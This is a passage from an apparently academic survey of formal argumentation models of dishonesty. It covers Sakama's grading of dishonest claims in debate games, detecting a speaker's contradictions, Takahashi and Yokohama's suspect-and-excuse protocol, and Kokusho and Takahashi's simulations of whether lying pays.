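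The claim most likely to win depends on what the opponent knows. In the office, "Anna is there, because nothing establishes that Ben is" is only incredible, but it fails if the opponent knows that Ben is there. The prosecutor's light argument is one grade worse, yet the lawyer could not undercut it, because only the prosecutor knew the light was broken. If two players share much of their knowledge, though, the grading order may offer some protection, because a false claim contradicts something the speaker believes, and an opponent who believes the same thing can use it to rebut the claim.

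### Are misleading claims useless?

Sakama dismisses misleading claims on the grounds that a player who can make one can also build a credible claim with the same conclusion. One can test this by applying his definitions of attack and defeat to an example that is not his. In this example, the player from the misleading case holds p ← not q, p ← q and q, and the opponent knows only ¬q.

The player can argue for p in two ways:

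| Argument for p | Grade | Conclusions | Assumption | Can ¬q defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ← not q | Misleading | p | not q | No |
| p ← q, with the fact q | Credible | p, q | none | Yes, by rebutting q |

The opponent can defeat the misleading argument only with an argument for q, which would undercut it, or one for ¬p, which would rebut it. He has neither, so the player wins at once. The credible argument includes q among its conclusions, and the opponent can rebut it with ¬q. The player can then only repeat q, so he loses if the rules forbid repeating a conclusion.

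The player thinks that today is a holiday and that the clinic opens on holidays, while the opponent thinks that today is an ordinary day. If the player gives his real reason, they will argue about the date. He can avoid this by saying that the clinic is open because nothing shows that today is a holiday, which he doesn't believe but the opponent has no reason to dispute. People often choose reasons to suit their listeners in this way, and it can work when the honest reason would not.

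A credible replacement may not exist. Suppose the player knows that the clinic is open if either Anna or Ben is working, and that one of them is working, but not which one. He also knows that today is a holiday, and he holds the rule that the clinic is open unless today is a holiday. He believes the clinic is open because both his answer sets contain that conclusion. But an argument that relies on Anna working is incredible, and so is one that relies on Ben working. His most truthful option is the misleading argument that the clinic is open because today is not a holiday.

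Misleading claims should therefore be included in the order, directly after credible ones. Sakama already ranks them there on his scale of truthfulness, and omits them only when he discusses strategy.

### Finding a claim by abduction

A player needs candidate arguments before he can compare their grades. He can find them by abduction, the backward search that Sakama uses for both honest and dishonest claims. *Abduction and Dialogical Proof in Argumentation and Logic Programming* (Booth, Gabbay and colleagues, 2014) describes Sakama's model, in which an explanation may add arguments to a framework, remove them, or do both.

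Suppose two people are planning a drive, and the opponent argues (X) that they should take the coast road because it is quicker. The player knows two more arguments. B attacks X on the grounds that the coast road is flooded, according to the radio. C attacks B on the grounds that the radio bulletin was a week old. In the player's grounded labelling, C is in, B is out and X is in, so he agrees with his opponent. If he wants to win anyway, he needs X to be out, which requires some attacker of X to be in.

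| Change to the player's framework | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| None | C, X | B |
| Remove C | B | X |
| Add D, that this morning's bulletin repeated the warning, which attacks C | B, D | C, X |
| Add E, that a lorry has overturned on the coast road, which attacks X | C, E | B, X |

Each change after the first row explains how X could be out. The resulting claim is honest only if the change is real. If the player turns on the radio and hears the warning repeated, he learns D and can honestly put forward B. If he has heard nothing new and plays B while keeping quiet about C, he is using an argument that his own framework rejects. If he reports an overturned lorry without evidence, he is making up an argument, which Sakama's logic-programming game does not allow.

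The search results can therefore help an honest player decide what to find out or a dishonest player decide what to hide.

Booth and colleagues turn the search into a dialogue between two imaginary players, a proponent and an opponent. It begins with a set of candidate frameworks: the original and one for each possible change to it. The opponent raises every attack on the proponent's argument that appears in any candidate. The proponent can answer an attack with a counterattack, which rules out the candidates that lack that counterattack. Or he can deny the attack, which rules out the candidates that contain it. He succeeds if at least one candidate is left when the opponent has no more attacks.

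A dialogue to find out how B could be in might start with three candidates: the original framework, the one without C, and the one with D. The opponent attacks B with C. If the proponent answers that D attacks C, only the framework with D is left, and he succeeds because nothing attacks D. If he denies that C attacks B, only the framework without C is left, and he also succeeds. No successful dialogue ends with the original framework, because C attacks B there and nothing attacks C. Booth and colleagues prove that a candidate's grounded labelling accepts the argument if and only if some successful dialogue ends with that candidate still in the set.

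When players hold rules instead of bare arguments, they can search for facts to add or remove, which logicians call extended abduction. In the trial, the defence lawyer needed to add the fact "witness", which the prosecutor supplied, so her claim was honest. The prosecutor needed to remove the fact "broken", which he could not honestly do, so he argued as if it were missing.

In Sakama's one-line programs, a player with a lower-grade claim also has to pretend more, because his program needs a larger change to support his argument. The player with the incredible claim already has an answer set that supports his argument, so he changes nothing. The player with the incorrect claim must remove q. The player with the false claim must remove both ¬q, which blocks his rule, and ¬p, which contradicts his conclusion.

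Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* (2011) had already used extended abduction to characterise lying, bullshitting and withholding information outside debate games. It distinguished deductive dishonesty, in which the speaker leads the hearer to deduce a wrong conclusion, from abductive dishonesty, in which the speaker prevents the hearer from finding the correct explanation for something. For example, a driver who never changed his engine oil might hide this from a mechanic, who then cannot work out why the engine failed.

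Sakama lets a player select the arguments in an explanation independently, whereas Booth and colleagues treat each change to a framework as a single package. They show that this is necessary when the arguments come from rules, because one fact may support several arguments and block others. If the dishonest prosecutor removes "broken" to argue that it was not dark, he also loses every argument that relies on the light being broken, such as a complaint that the landlord neglected the building.

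## Detecting contradictions in what a player has said

A judge needs the speaker's own rules to grade a claim, but his opponent can't see those rules during the game. The opponent sees only the arguments he has put forward. If two of them conflict, she can accuse him without knowing anything else about his private framework.

### The odd-path rule

The abstract of *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012) states that Sakama also discusses how a player can detect an opponent's dishonest arguments. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, describe such a method and attribute it to the fifth section of that paper. It uses paths, which are chains of arguments in which each one attacks the next. In their account, a listener counts an argument as deceptive under these conditions:

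- The speaker put forward both this argument and another one as acceptable.
- A path leads from one of the two arguments to the other, in either direction, and it has an odd number of attacks.
- The same player originally put forward every argument on the path.

Arisaka and colleagues do not define the symbol for the player in the last condition. It presumably refers to the speaker, since the listener is looking for contradictions in what the speaker has said.

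### Why an odd number of attacks signals conflict

Suppose two people are planning a trip to an island, and these arguments come up:

- A: The timetable is this year's, because the date is on the cover.
- B: We can ignore the timetable, because nothing shows that it is this year's.
- C: There is no ferry today, because the timetable lists none and nobody has announced an extra one.
- D: We should take the ferry today, because it is the cheapest way across.

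Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks D. A player who asserts both A and B contradicts himself, but he can assert A and C together because A defeats the only objection to C. A and D conflict even though they are three attacks apart. If A is accepted, B is rejected, and since nothing else attacks C, C is accepted and D is rejected. For example, a speaker who wants to take the ferry (D) undermines his own case by insisting that the timetable is this year's (A), because this defeats the claim that it is out of date (B) and so restores the argument against the ferry (C).

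The labels alternate in this way as long as each argument on the path has no attacker except the one before it. If the first argument is in, every argument an odd number of attacks after it is out.

In a debate game, each argument attacks the one the opponent has just made. Along the chain of moves, a player's arguments are therefore an even number of attacks apart, and the later ones defend the earlier ones. A path with an odd number of attacks can connect two of a player's arguments only if one of the players has attacked an argument from their own side.

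That player may be the opponent. Suppose the two travellers can return to earlier points. He proposes the ferry (A), and she objects that the timetable lists none (B). Later he wants to catch a bus from the same timetable. She replies that nothing shows it is this year's (C), and he points to the date on the cover (D). She has put forward B and C, which conflict, and they complete an odd path between his A and D. A listener who follows the rule doesn't accuse him, because of the condition about who put forward the arguments.

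The same condition makes longer paths redundant. If the speaker had asserted A, B, C and D himself, the first two assertions would already contradict each other. So a listener would catch the same players by checking only whether one of a player's arguments directly attacks another. Longer paths would matter only if a player could bring up an argument without endorsing it, for example by reporting what other people say.

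### Counting attacks and labelling arguments

A listener could drop the condition and count odd paths through anyone's arguments. She would then notice that the traveller has undermined his own proposal by defending the timetable. But she would also accuse players whose assertions are compatible. Suppose someone adds another argument:

- E: The ferry company has announced an extra ferry for today.

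E attacks C. Nothing attacks A or E, so both are in, B and C are out, and D is in. The timetable is this year's, and the ferry is running anyway. The path from A to D still has three attacks, but it no longer shows a conflict because E, which is not on the path, also attacks C.

A listener can avoid this mistake by taking all the arguments played so far and checking whether a single complete labelling accepts everything the player has asserted. The comparison below applies the definitions to the ferry example, which does not come from Sakama or from Arisaka and colleagues.

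| He asserted | Also in play | Rule with the condition | Odd path through anyone's arguments | Labelling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | nothing | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| A, C | B | no conflict | no conflict | no conflict |
| A, D | B, C | no conflict | conflict | conflict |
| A, D | B, C, E | no conflict | conflict | no conflict |
| D | C | no conflict | no conflict | conflict |

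The labelling test is stricter than the rule with the condition. No labelling accepts two arguments when one attacks the other, so a player who breaks the rule also fails the test. The test also detects some conflicts that the rule misses.

The last row shows that it can be too strict. The traveller has proposed the ferry, his companion has replied that there is none, and the traveller has no answer. Every labelling therefore rejects D, but the traveller has only lost the argument. The same thing happens in the trial when the defence lawyer argues that it was too dark for the witness to see. No labelling then accepts the prosecutor's eyewitness argument, although the prosecutor has made only honest claims.

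A listener could avoid treating every loser as a liar by running the test only right after the player's own moves, when he has had a chance to answer. Both sides in the trial then pass the test every time. A conflict still doesn't prove dishonesty. If the traveller knows about the extra ferry but hasn't mentioned it, his companion will find a conflict between A and D, which he can remove by telling her about the ferry.

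### Changing one's mind

Arisaka and colleagues object that an honest player may contradict himself because he has changed his mind. Their example comes from Mafia, a party game in which players have secret roles. Three players are left, a killer and two civilians, and one of the civilians may be a detective who knows everyone's role. They argue about who the killer is, and then each chooses someone to hang. If two of them choose the same player, that player's team loses.

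In the example, an ordinary civilian does not know that one of the players is a detective. He suspects two players of being the killer, the detective and the real killer. He first accuses the detective, who answers that she is the detective and accuses the real killer. If he is convinced and accuses the real killer instead, he has put forward two arguments that attack each other, so a listener who follows the odd-path rule will call him deceptive. Arisaka and colleagues consider this a false alarm because each time he made the accusation that seemed likelier to him.

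Sakama might not agree that the civilian was honest to begin with. In his 2013 version of the game, the civilian's first accusation would be graded incredible, and therefore dishonest, because it was only one of two guesses. But the rule would still be a poor way to detect this dishonesty. If the civilian had stuck to his first guess, he would have been just as uncertain, and the listener would have had no contradiction to point to.

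There are also false alarms by Sakama's own standard. His 2013 definitions allow the following exchange, which is not one of his examples:

1. The player argues that a meeting will go ahead, because nothing establishes that the chair is ill.
2. The opponent replies that the chair is ill and that the meeting will not go ahead if she is.
3. The player answers that the meeting will go ahead, because the chair is ill and her deputy takes over when she is.

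The player starts with one rule that the meeting will go ahead unless something establishes that the chair is ill, and another that it will go ahead if she is ill, because of the deputy. He learns of the illness only from his opponent. His first claim is credible because nothing he knows at that point suggests that the chair is ill. His last claim is also credible because a judge may add the opponent's statement to his rules, and the conclusion then follows.

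Yet his last argument concludes, among other things, that the chair is ill, and it undercuts his first argument, which assumed that nothing established this. Because he put forward both arguments, this single attack is enough for the rule to flag him. The labelling test would flag him too, because no labelling accepts both arguments. But he has held the same view of the meeting throughout and only changed his reason when he learned something new.

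A listener could allow for this by looking at what happened between the two assertions. The civilian changed his accusation after the detective answered it, and the player in the other example changed his reason after hearing about the illness. If someone has attacked an assertion since the player made it, the listener could treat it as withdrawn and check for contradictions only among the assertions the player still maintains.

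### Faking a change of mind

If changes of mind are forgiven, a dishonest player can fake one. Arisaka and colleagues describe a player who puts forward an argument he knows to be unacceptable and later needs another argument that attacks it. If he simply makes the new argument, his opponent may notice the conflict. So he also claims, falsely, that the first argument attacks the new one. The two arguments now appear to attack each other, like the civilian's two guesses, and he can say that either could have been right and that he has changed which one he favours.

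The odd-path rule still catches this player because there is a real attack between his arguments, but it catches the civilian for the same reason. If the listener excuses anyone who switches between two arguments that attack each other, neither is caught. Arisaka and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell the two cases apart unless the listener distinguishes arguments she knows to be facts from other arguments, and they build their own model around that distinction.

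The trick also depends on the listener being unable to check attacks. Arisaka and colleagues point out that the rule assumes players can see every attack between the arguments they know, even unannounced ones. In practice, a listener may overlook a real attack or believe in a false one. This is less of a problem in Sakama's 2013 version, where players can see the rules in each argument and work out the attacks themselves. For example, if the prosecutor claimed that his argument about the light attacks the fact that the light was broken, the defence lawyer could see that the argument only assumes the light was not broken, and that an assumption attacks nothing.

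### Lies that contradict nothing

A dishonest player can lie without contradicting himself. In the Mafia example, the killer replies to the detective that he is the detective and she is the killer. These claims are consistent, and he has no reason to contradict them by saying that he is the killer. The detective knows he is lying, because she knows his role and knows that he knows it, but the rule does not use her knowledge. Arisaka and colleagues therefore call this a false negative.

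The prosecutor's last claim in the trial goes undetected in the same way. In the chain of moves, his light argument is two attacks away from his eyewitness argument and four from his motive argument, and none of Sakama's definitions of attack applies between any two of the three, so the odd-path rule detects no contradiction. The labelling test doesn't detect one either, because one labelling accepts all three arguments and rejects both of the lawyer's. His claim conflicts only with the fact that the light was broken, which he has not disclosed.

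The lawyer could catch him if he later used the fact that the light was broken, say to argue that the landlord had neglected the building. That argument would undercut his claim about the light, and the odd-path rule would expose the conflict. She still would not know which of the two arguments was dishonest, because the rule accepts a path in either direction and so flags both the honest complaint about the landlord and the dishonest claim about the light.

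The threat of exposure limits what a dishonest player can say next. After the light argument, the prosecutor must avoid any argument concluding that the light was broken, even when that argument is true and would help him. The lying agents of Sklar and colleagues face a similar danger. The danger grows with the number of arguments a player has to make. It hardly matters to the prosecutor, who can win with his next move after the lie, and it doesn't exist for a player who makes only one claim.

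### Whether Sakama treated detection

Later authors disagree about whether Sakama covered detection. Kokusho and Takahashi write in *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* that he did not formalise the detection of deception or excuses for it. Their claim seems to contradict both his abstract and the account by Arisaka and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "deception", which Kokusho and Takahashi use for withholding arguments. A listener can't find a withheld argument by comparing the player's assertions, because the player never stated it. In this narrow sense, Kokusho and Takahashi can be right even if Sakama did offer a way to detect contradictions.

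Takahashi and Yokohama write in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues* that Sakama takes the speaker's point of view, and that the listener in his model neither suspects an argument nor exposes it as dishonest. That is hard to reconcile with the section on detection in his paper. They also make the more specific criticism that he defined no protocol for pointing out a lie or making an excuse. This is compatible with the rule that Arisaka and colleagues attribute to him, which lets a listener conclude that a speaker has contradicted himself but includes no move for accusing him and no chance for him to reply.

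Such a reply matters because honest players also fail the test. The civilian could explain that the detective had convinced him, and the traveller could mention the extra ferry. In his 2016 review, Heidenreich still listed detecting lies as an open question and noted that few authors had considered how to react to a detected lie.

A chance to reply would not help a listener find an argument the speaker has withheld, because she must first suspect that there is one. Takahashi and Yokohama argue that to suspect this, she must know, or at least predict, what the speaker believes.

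## Questioning a player who may be hiding an argument

Takahashi and Yokohama give each player an opponent model alongside the private framework. In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply with her to Professor Charlie's research laboratory. She knows that Charlie is generous but strict, and that Bob wants a professor who is generous and not strict. So she tells Bob that they should apply because Charlie is generous, and leaves out that he is strict. Bob has no reason to doubt her if he has never heard of Charlie, but if he knows that Charlie is strict and that Alice knows it too, he can accuse her of hiding it.

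Alice uses her model of Bob to choose what to say. In *What should an agent know not to fail in persuasion?*, Yokohama and Takahashi worked out how an honest player would do this. Their persuader predicts how each available argument would change the listener's beliefs. She avoids any argument that would lead him to reject the proposal, prefers one that would lead him to accept it, and stops once he agrees.

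Bob uses his model of Alice to check what she says. Takahashi and Yokohama assume that this model contains only arguments both players know, and that they agree about which arguments attack which. Bob builds the model from the part of his own knowledge that he can safely expect Alice to share, such as common sense and widely known facts, so it may leave out much of what she knows.

### Asserting, suspecting and excusing

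The persuader opens by asserting the argument she wants the listener to accept. The players then take turns, and each turn is one of three moves:

| Move | When a player may make it |
|---|---|
| Assert | The last move was not a suspicion. The argument attacks one that the opponent has put forward, and the player has not asserted it before. |
| Suspect | The last move was not a suspicion. In the player's model of the opponent, the argument attacks one that the opponent has put forward, and it is not out. |
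| Excuse | The last move was a suspicion. In the player's own framework, the excuse attacks the argument used in the suspicion, and this attack is not part of a loop. |

A player uses the "suspect" move to accuse another player of making one argument while hiding another. The accused player must respond immediately with an excuse. A player who could either assert or suspect must suspect, because Takahashi and Yokohama do not want a suspicious argument to pass without comment.

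An attack is part of a loop if following the arrows from the excuse to the suspicion eventually leads back to the excuse. For example, two arguments that attack each other form a loop, so neither can serve as an excuse against the other.

After each move, the new argument is added to the listener's private framework and both opponent models, along with any attacks between it and the arguments already there. The speaker's private framework stays the same. Sakama's players keep what they hear in a separate store, but here the listener adds it directly to his framework, since a graph can hold conflicting arguments, and then recomputes the grounded labelling.

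If a player can't answer a suspicion, the dialogue ends immediately and she counts as dishonest, even if she wasn't. Otherwise, it ends when neither player can assert or suspect anything more. The persuader then succeeds if her opening argument is in the listener's private framework, so having the last word is not enough.

Kokusho and Takahashi, who later simulated this protocol, point out that suspecting is more advantageous than asserting, because an opponent without an excuse loses immediately. Suspicion also carries little risk, because the rules set no penalty if the opponent answers it. The accuser can use an argument he does not accept himself, as long as he thinks the opponent has not ruled it out.

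### Dishonest arguments and suspicious ones

An argument is honest if it is labelled "in" in the speaker's own framework when she puts it forward, and dishonest if it is labelled "out" or "undecided". These two categories replace Sakama's five grades. An argument is suspicious if it is not labelled "in" in the listener's model of the speaker.

|  | In in Bob's model of Alice, so not suspicious | Not in in Bob's model of Alice, so suspicious |
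|---|---|---|
| **In in Alice's framework, so honest** | Alice can answer the objection that Charlie is strict, and Bob knows her answer. | Alice can answer the objection, but Bob does not know her answer. |
| **Not in in Alice's framework, so dishonest** | Alice knows the objection and cannot answer it, but Bob does not realise that she knows it. | Alice knows the objection and cannot answer it, and Bob realises this. |

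Takahashi and Yokohama intend their formal test to cover withholding, but it misses one case. If Alice hides an objection that she can answer, her argument is still in (accepted), so she counts as honest under the test.

 

The test covers outright falsehoods as well as hidden arguments. In Kokusho and Takahashi's version of the example, Alice says that Charlie is generous, though she and Bob both know he is not. Bob suspects her, using the argument that Charlie is not generous. Alice knows that argument, and it makes the label of her own argument "out". The labels do not distinguish this lie from a true statement that leaves out an unanswerable objection.

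In *Strategic Persuasion Dialogue Based on an Argumentation System Using an Opponent Model*, Yokohama and Takahashi show that the success of a dishonest argument can depend on what the listener thinks the speaker knows. In their example, Alice knows a strong argument against applying to Professor Charlie, that he is strict, and she cannot answer it. She dishonestly tells Bob that they should apply because Charlie is generous. In one version, Bob has never heard that Charlie is strict, and his model of Alice contains only the rule that generous professors are worth applying to, so he suspects nothing and she persuades him. In another version, Bob thinks Alice knows the case against strict professors. He accuses her of dishonesty and she loses, although she knows and says the same things as before.

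### Three conversations about the laboratory

Takahashi and Yokohama work through three conversations in which Alice's opening argument is honest but suspicious. They use these arguments, to which the table gives short names:

| Name | Argument | Attacks | Label in Alice's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Apply to Charlie's laboratory, because he is generous. | none | in |
| Strict | Do not apply, because Charlie is strict and Bob dislikes strict professors. | Generous | out |
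| Promotion | Apply even though he is strict, because he can help with Bob's promotion. | Strict | in |
| Grade | Charlie is not strict, because he gave Alice an excellent grade for a weak report. | Strict | out |
| Failures | Charlie is strict enough that some students failed. | Grade | in |

Bob thinks Alice knows Strict and Failures, but he does not know about Promotion or Grade. When she opens with Generous, his model has Strict labelled "in" and Generous labelled "out", so he suspects her of hiding Strict. The labels then depend on her excuses. In the last column, she also uses an argument about a notice board.

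| Argument | After the opening | After Grade | After Promotion instead | After Grade and Notice board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | out | out | in | in |
| Strict | in | in | out | out |
| Failures | in | in | in | out |
| Grade | absent | out | absent | in |
| Promotion | absent | absent | in | absent |
| Notice board | absent | absent | absent | in |

Suppose Alice answers with Grade. This excuse is dishonest, because she knows some students failed. Bob thinks she knows this, so he suspects her again, this time of hiding Failures. She has no argument against it, and the dialogue ends with Alice counted as dishonest.

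Her opening argument was honest, but she never clears it of suspicion. She could have defended it with Promotion, which attacks Strict, but she now has to answer Failures instead. If Bob had repeated his suspicion about Strict, which the rules allow, she could still have used Promotion. Her defeat therefore doesn't prove that everything she said was dishonest.

If Alice answers with Promotion immediately, she removes Bob's suspicion in one move. In Bob's model, Promotion is in, so Strict is out and Generous is in. He may still disagree with her if he knows an objection that he does not expect her to know, and he can assert it in the ordinary way. Alice persuades him only if, in his own framework, Generous is in at the end.

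She counts as honest here even though she chose the reason that would please Bob and discussed Charlie's strictness only after he raised it. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) study this kind of steering in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*. In their account, manipulation requires an intention to change the hearer's belief, concealment, and an actual change of belief, but not a false statement. They give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and follow the hearer's belief over several moves until it crosses a threshold. Takahashi and Yokohama, by contrast, test each argument separately and do not consider the speaker's intentions.

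In the third conversation, Alice answers with Grade, and Bob again suspects her of hiding Failures. This time she can reply that the failures are only a rumour, because the notice board showed that all the students passed. But she knows an argument against this reply, and Bob does not know that she knows it. Takahashi and Yokohama do not say what the argument is. For example, the notice board might have listed a different course. Her second excuse would then be as dishonest as her first.

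But in Bob's model nothing attacks Notice board, so it is in. That makes Failures out, Grade in, Strict out and Generous in, and Bob has no suspicion left. Alice clears herself when she gives two dishonest excuses, though she loses when she gives only one. She could also have cleared herself honestly with Promotion.

### Why an honest speaker has an answer

Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a speaker who has just made an honest argument can answer a suspicion about it with an honest excuse.

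1. A is honest, so it is in in Alice's framework.
2. Bob may suspect her with B only if B attacks A in his model of her.
3. His model contains nothing that Alice does not know, so B attacks A in her framework too.
4. An argument that is in has only attackers that are out, so B is out in her framework.
5. An argument that is out has an attacker that is in. Call this attacker C.
6. Alice already knew B, so hearing it changes nothing in her framework. C is still in, and she can use it as an honest excuse.

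Bob may also find C suspicious, but by the same reasoning, Alice then has an honest answer to his next suspicion. If she has no excuse, her last argument must have been dishonest. In the conversation she loses, this argument is Grade.

The proof doesn't account for the ban on loops, which can invalidate it. Suppose that, of three students, Dana says that Charlie is strict and that Fred is unreliable, Erik says that Dana is unreliable, and Fred says that Erik is unreliable. Alice also knows that Fred has never met Erik, which defeats Fred's statement. In her framework, Fred's statement is therefore out, which makes Erik's in and Dana's out, so Alice can honestly propose the laboratory.

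Bob thinks that Alice knows only Dana's statement, and he suspects her of hiding it. Her only excuse is Erik's statement, which attacks Dana's. But Dana's statement attacks Fred's, and Fred's attacks Erik's, so the excuse is part of a loop, which the rules forbid. Alice therefore counts as dishonest, even though every assumption about Bob's model holds.

The ban solves a problem that Yokohama and Takahashi found in the earlier version of the protocol. In that version, players answered accusations with ordinary assertions, which they could not repeat, so a player could not use a good answer she had already asserted. They proposed a separate excuse move that players could repeat, but then the dialogue might never end. To prevent this, they suggested banning only excuses that the suspicion attacks.

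That narrower ban would preserve the guarantee for honest speakers. In each round, the method for finding the grounded labelling accepts arguments that no remaining argument attacks, then labels out the arguments they attack. If B goes out this way, it was still present when its attacker was accepted, so B cannot attack that argument, and Alice can use it as an excuse. But the narrower ban would not always end the dialogue. If Bob thought that Alice also knew Fred's statement, the two could cycle through the three students' statements forever, with Alice using dishonest excuses when necessary.

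The proof also assumes that Bob suspects the argument Alice has just made, whereas the rules let him go back to any earlier one. In Kokusho and Takahashi's version, which lets players pass, this allows the following exchange:

1. Alice proposes the laboratory because Charlie is generous. She knows no objection.
2. Bob asserts that Charlie is retiring next year, which is news to her.
3. Alice has no answer and passes.
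4. Bob suspects her of hiding the fact that Charlie is retiring.

The last move is legal because Bob's assertion was added to his model of Alice when he made it. Alice cannot answer it, so she counts as dishonest for hiding something Bob told her. Kokusho and Takahashi note that a player who starts with an empty opponent model can expose an opponent this way, and they call it counter-intuitive. In this example, Bob has shown only that Alice lost the argument. A designer could prevent this by letting players suspect only the last argument, or by checking what the model contained before the speaker made her argument.

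### When the listener's model is wrong

Step 3 of the proof fails if Bob wrongly assumes that Alice knows an argument. Suppose Alice has heard only that Charlie is generous. Bob assumes that everyone in the department knows Charlie is strict, so he includes Strict in his model of her.

Alice proposes the laboratory. Nothing in her framework attacks Generous, so her argument is honest. In Bob's model, Strict is in and Generous is out, so he suspects her. Strict now enters her framework for the first time. She knows of no argument against it, so Strict is now in and Generous out in her framework too. She would now agree with Bob, but the rules let her respond only with an excuse that attacks Strict. She has none, so she counts as dishonest.

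Alice would naturally reply that she didn't know. But this doesn't count as an excuse, because it doesn't attack the argument that Charlie is strict. Bob's suspicion combines an objection to the proposal with a claim that Alice knew the objection, and she can use an excuse to dispute only the objection. A designer could add a move for denying knowledge, but a dishonest player would use it too, so Bob would need other evidence of what she knew.

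If Alice had known about Promotion, she could have answered Strict even on first hearing it. A false accusation therefore most harms a speaker who knows little about the subject, like Caminada's Alex, who sincerely believes his claim but has never heard the main objection to it.

Bob's model can be wrong in other ways, with different results:

| Error in Bob's model of Alice | Possible result |
|---|---|
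| It omits an objection that she knows. | He misses a dishonest argument. |
| It omits an answer that she knows. | He suspects an honest argument, and she can clear it. |
| It includes an objection that she does not know. | He suspects an honest argument, and she may be unable to clear it. |
| It includes an answer that she does not know. | He misses a dishonest argument because he thinks she can defend it. |

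Takahashi and Yokohama's assumption allows omissions but rules out the errors in the last two rows. They leave models without this assumption to future work. In practice, Bob can come closer to satisfying it by attributing to Alice only what he has good evidence she knows, such as what she has already said. He will then accuse fewer honest speakers but miss more hidden objections.

### When a speaker can clear herself

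A dishonest speaker can also escape suspicion, as Alice does with the notice board. Takahashi and Yokohama give a condition under which a speaker who chooses her excuses well can always clear a suspicious argument. It applies when the relevant part of her framework is a tree, with the opening argument at the root, objections to it one level down, answers to those objections below them, and so on.

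A line of play in this tree includes every objection to each argument the speaker uses, but only one answer to each objection that she can answer. In the conversation about the notice board, Alice has two lines:

- She answers Strict with Promotion, and nothing attacks Promotion.
- She answers Strict with Grade and Failures with Notice board, but she cannot answer the objection that the notice board listed a different course.

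The speaker can clear herself if, on some line, she can answer every objection that the listener thinks she knows. An objection she cannot answer does no harm if it is missing from his model of what she knows. The line through Grade works for Alice because she can answer Strict and Failures, which are in Bob's model, and the objection about the different course is not in it.

To check the condition, one first has to fill some gaps in Bob's model. At the start, it contains Failures but not Grade, so Failures attacks nothing until Alice plays Grade, which it then attacks. Takahashi and Yokohama therefore add arguments such as Grade in advance, then compare a line from the completed model with one of Alice's lines. Her line must contain all of Bob's line and answer every objection that his leaves unanswered.

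By this definition, the condition covers the line through Grade but not the line through Promotion, because the Promotion line does not contain Grade. Promotion still clears Alice immediately, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A speaker who fails it may still be able to clear herself.

A speaker who has a good line can still lose by choosing another. In the conversation that Alice loses, she chose Grade when she could have used Promotion. She cannot check the condition for herself because she cannot see Bob's model. If she uses Grade and Notice board, she risks Bob knowing about her unanswered objection. She does not need to guess what he knows if she uses Promotion, because she can answer every objection that she knows on that line, and an accurate model of her contains no others.

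## Measuring whether dishonesty helps

Takahashi and Yokohama proved when a dishonest speaker can clear herself, but they didn't measure how often dishonesty helps. In 2018, Kokusho and Takahashi wrote a program that plays dialogues under the suspect-and-excuse protocol and counts each speaker's wins. They called their work the first evaluation of dishonest argumentation.

### Playing out every dialogue

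The program works on trees of arguments, with the persuader's opening claim at the root. Each tree has fewer than 20 arguments, including five to seven that nothing attacks, and no argument has more than three attackers. Kokusho and Takahashi based these limits on experiments in which people argued about a social issue.

One player knows the whole tree and the other knows about half of it. One player's opponent model contains everything that both players know, and the other's is empty. Varying which player has the fuller knowledge and which has the fuller model gives four combinations. Kokusho and Takahashi ran 50 cases for each combination, using five trees and ten sets of starting knowledge. In every case, the program played out all the dialogues that the rules allow.

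The persuader wins a dialogue if the listener ends up accepting her opening claim, or if she accuses him and he has no excuse. She is "dominant" in a case if she wins at least as many dialogues as she loses, for example if she wins 125 and loses 67. An honest player may make only honest arguments, while a dishonest player may make any argument he knows, including honest ones.

In this table, the listener is dishonest throughout, and both players may pass whenever they like.

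| Who knows the whole tree | Who has a model of the other | Honest persuader dominant | Dishonest persuader dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Persuader | 32% (16 cases) | 36% (18 cases) |
| Persuader | Listener | 60% (30 cases) | 62% (31 cases) |
| Listener | Persuader | 40% (20 cases) | 40% (20 cases) |
| Listener | Listener | 40% (20 cases) | 40% (20 cases) |

The difference was never more than two cases in 50, and was three in 200 overall. When the persuader was dishonest, the percentages were the same whether the listener was honest or dishonest.

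Which half of the tree the listener knew seems to have mattered far more. A dishonest persuader who knew the whole tree was dominant in 18 cases when she had a model of the listener, but in 31 when she had none. Kokusho and Takahashi had expected a model to help her, and they attribute the result to the listener's starting knowledge, which differed between the two sets of cases.

### The rules on passing

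Changing the passing rules also had larger effects than allowing dishonesty. When both players were dishonest and could pass only if they had no other move, a persuader who knew half the tree and had a model of the listener was dominant in 32 cases instead of 20. A persuader who knew the whole tree and had no model was dominant in 25 instead of 31.

Kokusho and Takahashi also ran the dialogues as a debate game, in which the winner depends on the arguments the players have made, not on what the listener privately accepts. When the persuader knew the whole tree and had a model of the listener, she was dominant in 34 per cent of cases if the listener could pass only when he had no other move, and in 68 per cent if he could pass at any time.

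The listener did badly with this freedom because the program gave him no goal and followed every legal choice. It also made the persuader pass as soon as he did, which ended the game with her claim standing. Many of her extra wins were therefore games in which he passed while he still had something to say.

Kokusho and Takahashi write that this freedom makes the persuader dominant more often, but their figures show one exception. When she knew half the tree and had a model of the listener, her share fell from 44 to 32 per cent. With the same knowledge and model, it had been only 16 per cent when the listener kept arguing after she passed.

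### Catching an opponent by being dishonest

In two of the cases, an honest persuader could not win any dialogue, but a dishonest one could win some by exposing the listener's dishonesty. Kokusho and Takahashi explain that a dishonest persuader makes more arguments and so has more chances to do so.

The laboratory example can show how this works, with two new arguments. Suppose Alice and Bob both know all of these, and Alice knows that Bob does:

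| Name | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Do not apply, because Charlie is strict. | Alice's proposal to apply |
| Grade | Charlie is not strict, because he gave Alice an excellent grade for a weak report. | Strict |
| Failures | Charlie is strict enough that some students failed. | Grade |
| Assistant | The grade proves nothing, because Charlie's assistant marked the report. | Grade |
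| Leave | The assistant was on leave and marked nothing. | Assistant |

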